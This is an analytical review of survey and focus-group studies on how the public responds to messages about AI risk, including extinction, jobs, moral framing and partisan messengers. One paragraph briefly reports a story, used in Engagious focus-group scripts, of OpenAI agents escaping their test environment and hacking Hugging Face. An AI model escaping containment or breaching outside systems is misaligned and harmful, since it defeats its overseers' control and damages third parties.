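In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which had already found in its surveys that existential risk ranked last among people's worries.

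This kind of test ranks messages against each other and has no control group, so it can't show whether all, some or none of them changed people's minds. It is also easier to say that a message would make you sign a petition than to sign one. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

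Trump voters responded unusually well to the messages about weapons of mass destruction. This result should be tested again before anyone uses it to seek conservative support, because the sample can have included only a few hundred Trump voters and the researchers compared many groups. The low score for existential risk is more believable because it recurred in nearly every group.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to grasp dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they borrowed these explanations from other subjects and haven't tested them on AI. The best way to campaign also depends on which explanation is right. A vivid story about an AI escaping should put people off further if they can't bear to think about death, but it should help if they merely have nothing to picture.

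Focus groups in the summer of 2026 point towards the second explanation. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

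However, the company also made other changes to the August script. It added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. No group heard the old script in August for comparison. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no scores or group sizes in its summary, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

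Even in July, participants supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", but not a prohibition on superintelligence. A campaign for testing may therefore not need to persuade anyone that extinction is a risk. The finding gives less support to Geoffrey Miller's decision to spend most of his NatCon speech on other subjects, because he wanted a ban. Some conservative men in the groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to what Miller and Bernie Sanders want than to Bannon's quarantine.

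In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, invented for the study, or no statement. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. With about 2,850 people in each group, the standard error of these differences is about 1.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the pessimistic statement's effect.

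The pessimistic statement had more influence on people who had started out favourable to the technology, so a warning about work can influence people who don't already agree with it. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of an AI model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restricting the technology, for example through an automation tax, but not support for redistribution. Bannon's listeners might likewise accept a warning about jobs and still reject the welfare payments that some people propose in response.

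Almost 43 per cent of Battiston's respondents said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3 per cent did. Battiston and colleagues conclude in their title that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. But the fall they report in willingness to sign, of about three points, followed the statements that weren't pessimistic, which are unlike Bannon's speeches.

### An evening at Harvard

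Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a live talk rather than a paragraph read on a screen. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers to both surveys could be matched, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

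People new to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine went up and none went down. Of the ten self-described experts, two went down and none went up. These groups are small. The survey also offered only seven ranges to choose from, so a move of one step in the middle of the scale counted as a shift of 20 points.

Only about an hour passed between the two surveys, so news and elections can't explain the change. But there was no control group that heard a different talk and answered twice, so nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the mood of the room, politeness to the speaker, or second thoughts on seeing a question again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure. About 180 people attended, and those unmoved by the talk may have been more likely to skip the second survey. Soares also had a stake in the result because he gave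 the talk and co-wrote the study.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk on Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 per cent average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93 per cent already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The study is therefore weak evidence of how *War Room*'s audience responded to Soares. It also doesn't support Miller's claim that people worry more the more they know, since familiarity with the subject didn't predict the audience's estimates before the talk.

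### Faith and moral language

The nearest evidence on whether religious or moral language reaches people whom talk of extinction doesn't comes from Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Toscano is the NatCon speaker who proposed an alliance with labour unions, and their publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against overriding state AI laws. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and tested quotations about AI without naming the speakers:

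| Speaker (hidden from respondents) | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Leo's quotation used moral language and ranked first, but he asked for something few people would refuse. He didn't say that building AI was sinful or that anyone should stop, and an atheist could agree with the whole quotation. Andreessen's quotation also used moral language, and it ranked last. Toscano and Stone didn't include a quotation about extinction, so we can't tell from their ranking whether Leo's would have ranked above one.

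Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a religious theme in their study. In the Engagious focus groups, the claim that AI is dehumanising scored much better than the claim it replaced, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. This counts slightly against the view that human dignity is a conservative appeal, though focus groups can't settle the matter.

It isn't clear that anyone has tested the claim directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an argument for prohibiting superintelligence because it might kill everyone, an argument for prohibiting it because building it usurps the place of God, or something unrelated. They would compare the effects on regular churchgoers with the effects on everyone else, and survey both groups again a month later. Suppose half the sample goes to church regularly, and the religious argument's advantage over the extinction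 argument is five percentage points larger among churchgoers than among others. The researchers would need about 12,500 people reading the two arguments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

### Bannon's name on the message

Toscano and Stone hid the speakers' names so that feelings about the speakers wouldn't affect the answers. Their ranking therefore can't show how many Democrats would still agree with Hawley's words after learning that a Republican senator said them.

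In a second test, Toscano and Stone did vary a politician's party at random. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting company liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting a federal override of state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best, even among his own voters, but not elsewhere. That last result depends on dividing the sample by candidate, position, voter and type of state, which leaves about 170 people in an average group, so the figure for any one group could easily be off by several points by chance. The test measured support for the candidate rather than the policy, so it can't show whether a Republican sponsor makes Democrats like a policy less.

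*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told partisans about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. They also asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop immediately. This design can test whether people excuse their own party for misusing AI, but not whether they reject a warning because the other party gave it.

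The conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, even though Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump. But the script cited all three together, and the listeners may have distrusted company bosses of any party. Battiston and colleagues used invented politicians, so their results don't show how people would respond to a familiar one.

None of these studies directly tests whether Bannon drives Democrats away from a prohibition. A direct test would give people the same paragraph supporting a prohibition, signed by Bannon, Sanders, both, a well-known pastor or nobody, while a control group read no paragraph. If Democrats who read Bannon's version were less supportive than Democrats who read the unsigned one, his name would have weakened the paragraph's effect. He would have driven them away only if they were also less supportive than Democrats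 who read nothing. The version signed by both Bannon and Sanders would be the most useful to the Future of Life Institute, which put the two men on one stage without any published evidence about how voters would react.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real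 headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They didn't lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the third, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

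One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The experiments also differed in design, as participants rated every statement in the third but only one of each kind in the second.

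Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence does count against that claim for ordinary readers over the time it takes to complete a survey.

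But the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also about legislators, editors and donors, who have limited time and money. Even if a person can worry about two dangers at once, a committee that spends its morning on extinction has less time for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes individual concern from funding and regulatory attention, and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects the latter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical of critics' frequent argument that such talk distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and even if the talk did attract money, that money need not have distracted anyone. In the 2025 fight over state AI laws, risks to children got far more attention than loss of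 control.

Researchers could test the institutional version of the critics' claim by offering randomly chosen state legislators a briefing on extinction, a briefing on chatbots and children, or neither. They would then count the bills and hearing questions on each subject over the next session. If legislators who heard about extinction did less about children than those who had no briefing, that would support the critics' claim about legislatures, even if it is wrong about newspaper readers.
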